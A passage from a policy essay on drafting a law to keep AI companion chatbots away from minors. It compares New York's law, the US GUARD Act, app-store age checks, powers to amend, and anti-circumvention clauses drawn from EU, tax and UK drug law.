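The draft also has to cover AI girlfriend apps run from abroad. New York's rule depends on where the user is, and the state's attorney general may sue people "within or outside the state". The GUARD Act's original text covered anyone who offered a chatbot to individuals in the United States, but the committee's version dropped those words. A foreign seller might cite the change to argue that Congress didn't mean the law to cover foreign sellers.

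A rule based on the user's location also covers companies that never sought local customers. If a 17-year-old from Toronto opens a small Canadian app on a weekend trip to New York, the app's operator falls under New York law and could face a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Many small operators will block users in the state to avoid that risk. A determined seller can ignore a court, as Clearview AI ignored its EU fines.

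In New York, if a corporate group purposely and unreasonably structures itself to avoid liability, and the structure would frustrate recovery, a court must hold the affiliated companies jointly liable. This helps when a poor company runs the chatbot and a rich company in the same group owns the brand, provided the rich one has assets within reach.

The draft could reach some of the remaining sellers by requiring app stores to remove companion chatbots that a regulator has listed and to pass on users' ages. The GUARD Act would let operators rely on age information from an app store or operating system if it came from verified identification. An app store has less to gain than the chatbot's maker from letting a child through, though it may still take a share of subscription revenue.

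The drawback is that people who never use chatbots also have to prove their age. California's Digital Age Assurance Act already requires app makers in general to request age data when someone downloads and launches an app. A cautious store might also remove Camille. These duties don't cover websites or models that people run at home.

### Letting somebody amend the ban

The draft needs a power to amend so that it can cover products like the midnight diary. New York's attorney general can prohibit, by regulation, any other design feature that simulates companionship or an interpersonal relationship, and so could ban the diary without waiting for the legislature. The GUARD Act would give the US attorney general a much weaker power, because regulations could impose only requirements that the Act expressly authorises.

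A power as wide as New York's makes the law harder to predict. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, said the 12 features are already broadly worded and somewhat undefined (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Companies had 65 days between the signing and the start of the law, about half the notice the EU gave for its deepfake ban. A compromise is to let the attorney general add features at any time, but with a few months' notice, and have each addition expire unless the legislature confirms it.

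### The clause against circumvention

An anti-circumvention clause would apply from the first day, whereas an amendment takes effect only after someone has noticed the diary and written a rule. ESMA (2018) included such a clause in its binary options ban, prohibiting anyone from "knowingly and intentionally" taking part in activities whose "object or effect" was to get round the ban.

"Object or effect" describes the activity, which can count as circumvention because of its result even if its stated aim was innocent. "Knowingly and intentionally" describes the participant, so an app store that doesn't know it is hosting a disguised product doesn't breach the clause. EU sanctions law uses the same wording. In a 2011 case about a furnace destined for Iran, the EU's Court of Justice held that participants act knowingly and intentionally if they know their participation may have the effect of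 circumventing the sanctions and accept that possibility. If courts read ESMA's clause in the same way, a regulator would not have to find an email in which the seller admits the plan.

The AI Act has no general clause against circumvention, though its rule on output used in the EU is meant to block one way around the Act, and the 2026 amendments deal with users who get around a model's safeguards. EU lawmakers have written a general clause in the Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest technology platforms. In the AI Act, such a clause would matter most against the lawful manoeuvres that Yew and colleagues describe.

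EU courts also recognise a general principle against abuse of law. In the leading case, a German company exported starch to Switzerland, collected an export subsidy and brought the starch straight back. The Court allowed the authorities to reclaim the money because the company had met the conditions artificially. But it held in a later tax case that a finding of abuse can't justify a penalty without a clear legal basis, so a regulator could hardly use the principle to fine an AI company 7% of its turnover.

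The clause in the companion draft would catch the diary and two sister apps, one providing a girlfriend chatbot that forgets and the other storing its memories. An honest developer of a diary app would also worry about the clause, because she keeps selling the app knowing that some customers paste their entries into chatbots. Limiting the clause to activities with no substantial purpose other than circumvention would protect that developer, but a seller could then invent a second purpose to escape it.

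### What tax and drug law add

Tax authorities have faced this choice for decades, and many now have a general anti-avoidance rule. The UK's rule, in force since 2013, lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of "abusive" arrangements. An arrangement is abusive if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable way to act under the tax rules. That high threshold protects ordinary tax planning. The authority must ask an independent panel for its opinion before acting. The panel publishes its opinions in anonymised form, and the first concerned a scheme to pay employees in gold bullion.

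At first, a taxpayer who lost under the UK rule paid little more than the tax they had tried to avoid. Lawmakers added a penalty of 60% of that tax only in 2016, after three years of experience with the rule. Someone who misjudges Article 5 can lose far more than the product ever earned, so vague wording does more harm there.

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 is the closest parallel to a ban by effect. Sellers of "legal highs" had been switching to a slightly different molecule each time the government banned one, much as a broker could add a cent to a payout. The Act instead forbids supplying any substance that affects people's minds by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition alone would have banned coffee and wine, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines.

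The definition and the exemptions both soon caused trouble. Government advisers concluded that "poppers", a recreational drug that people inhale, were outside the Act because they act on the brain only indirectly. In 2017 two trials over nitrous oxide collapsed after judges treated the gas as an exempt medicine, and the Court of Appeal then ruled that canisters sold for parties were not exempt. The broad clause covered those sales until 2023, when the government settled the question by banning nitrous oxide by name under the older drug laws.

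A 2018 Home Office review found that the Act had largely ended open sale of the drugs in high-street shops, but that street dealing continued and some vulnerable groups, such as homeless people, still used them. A ban on AI companions would probably have similar results, with the well-known apps complying and the loneliest teenagers most likely to look for apps that don't.

An effect clause would be harder to apply to chatbots than it was to drugs, because no laboratory can measure whether a chatbot has become a child's friend. Laboratories can test whether a chemical acts on nerve cells, and people still argued about whether the clause covered poppers.

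The tax rule suggests a way to limit the damage from vague wording. The companion ban could fine sellers for the listed behaviours, such as expressing romantic interest in a child. Under the anti-circumvention clause, sellers could first get an order to stop and be fined only if they carried on. An independent panel could publish its opinion on each case. The seller of the midnight diary would keep what it had earned before the order, unless a court could also take its profits, as New York's law allows. But the makers of Camille wouldn't face a ruinous fine for misjudging what the clause covers.
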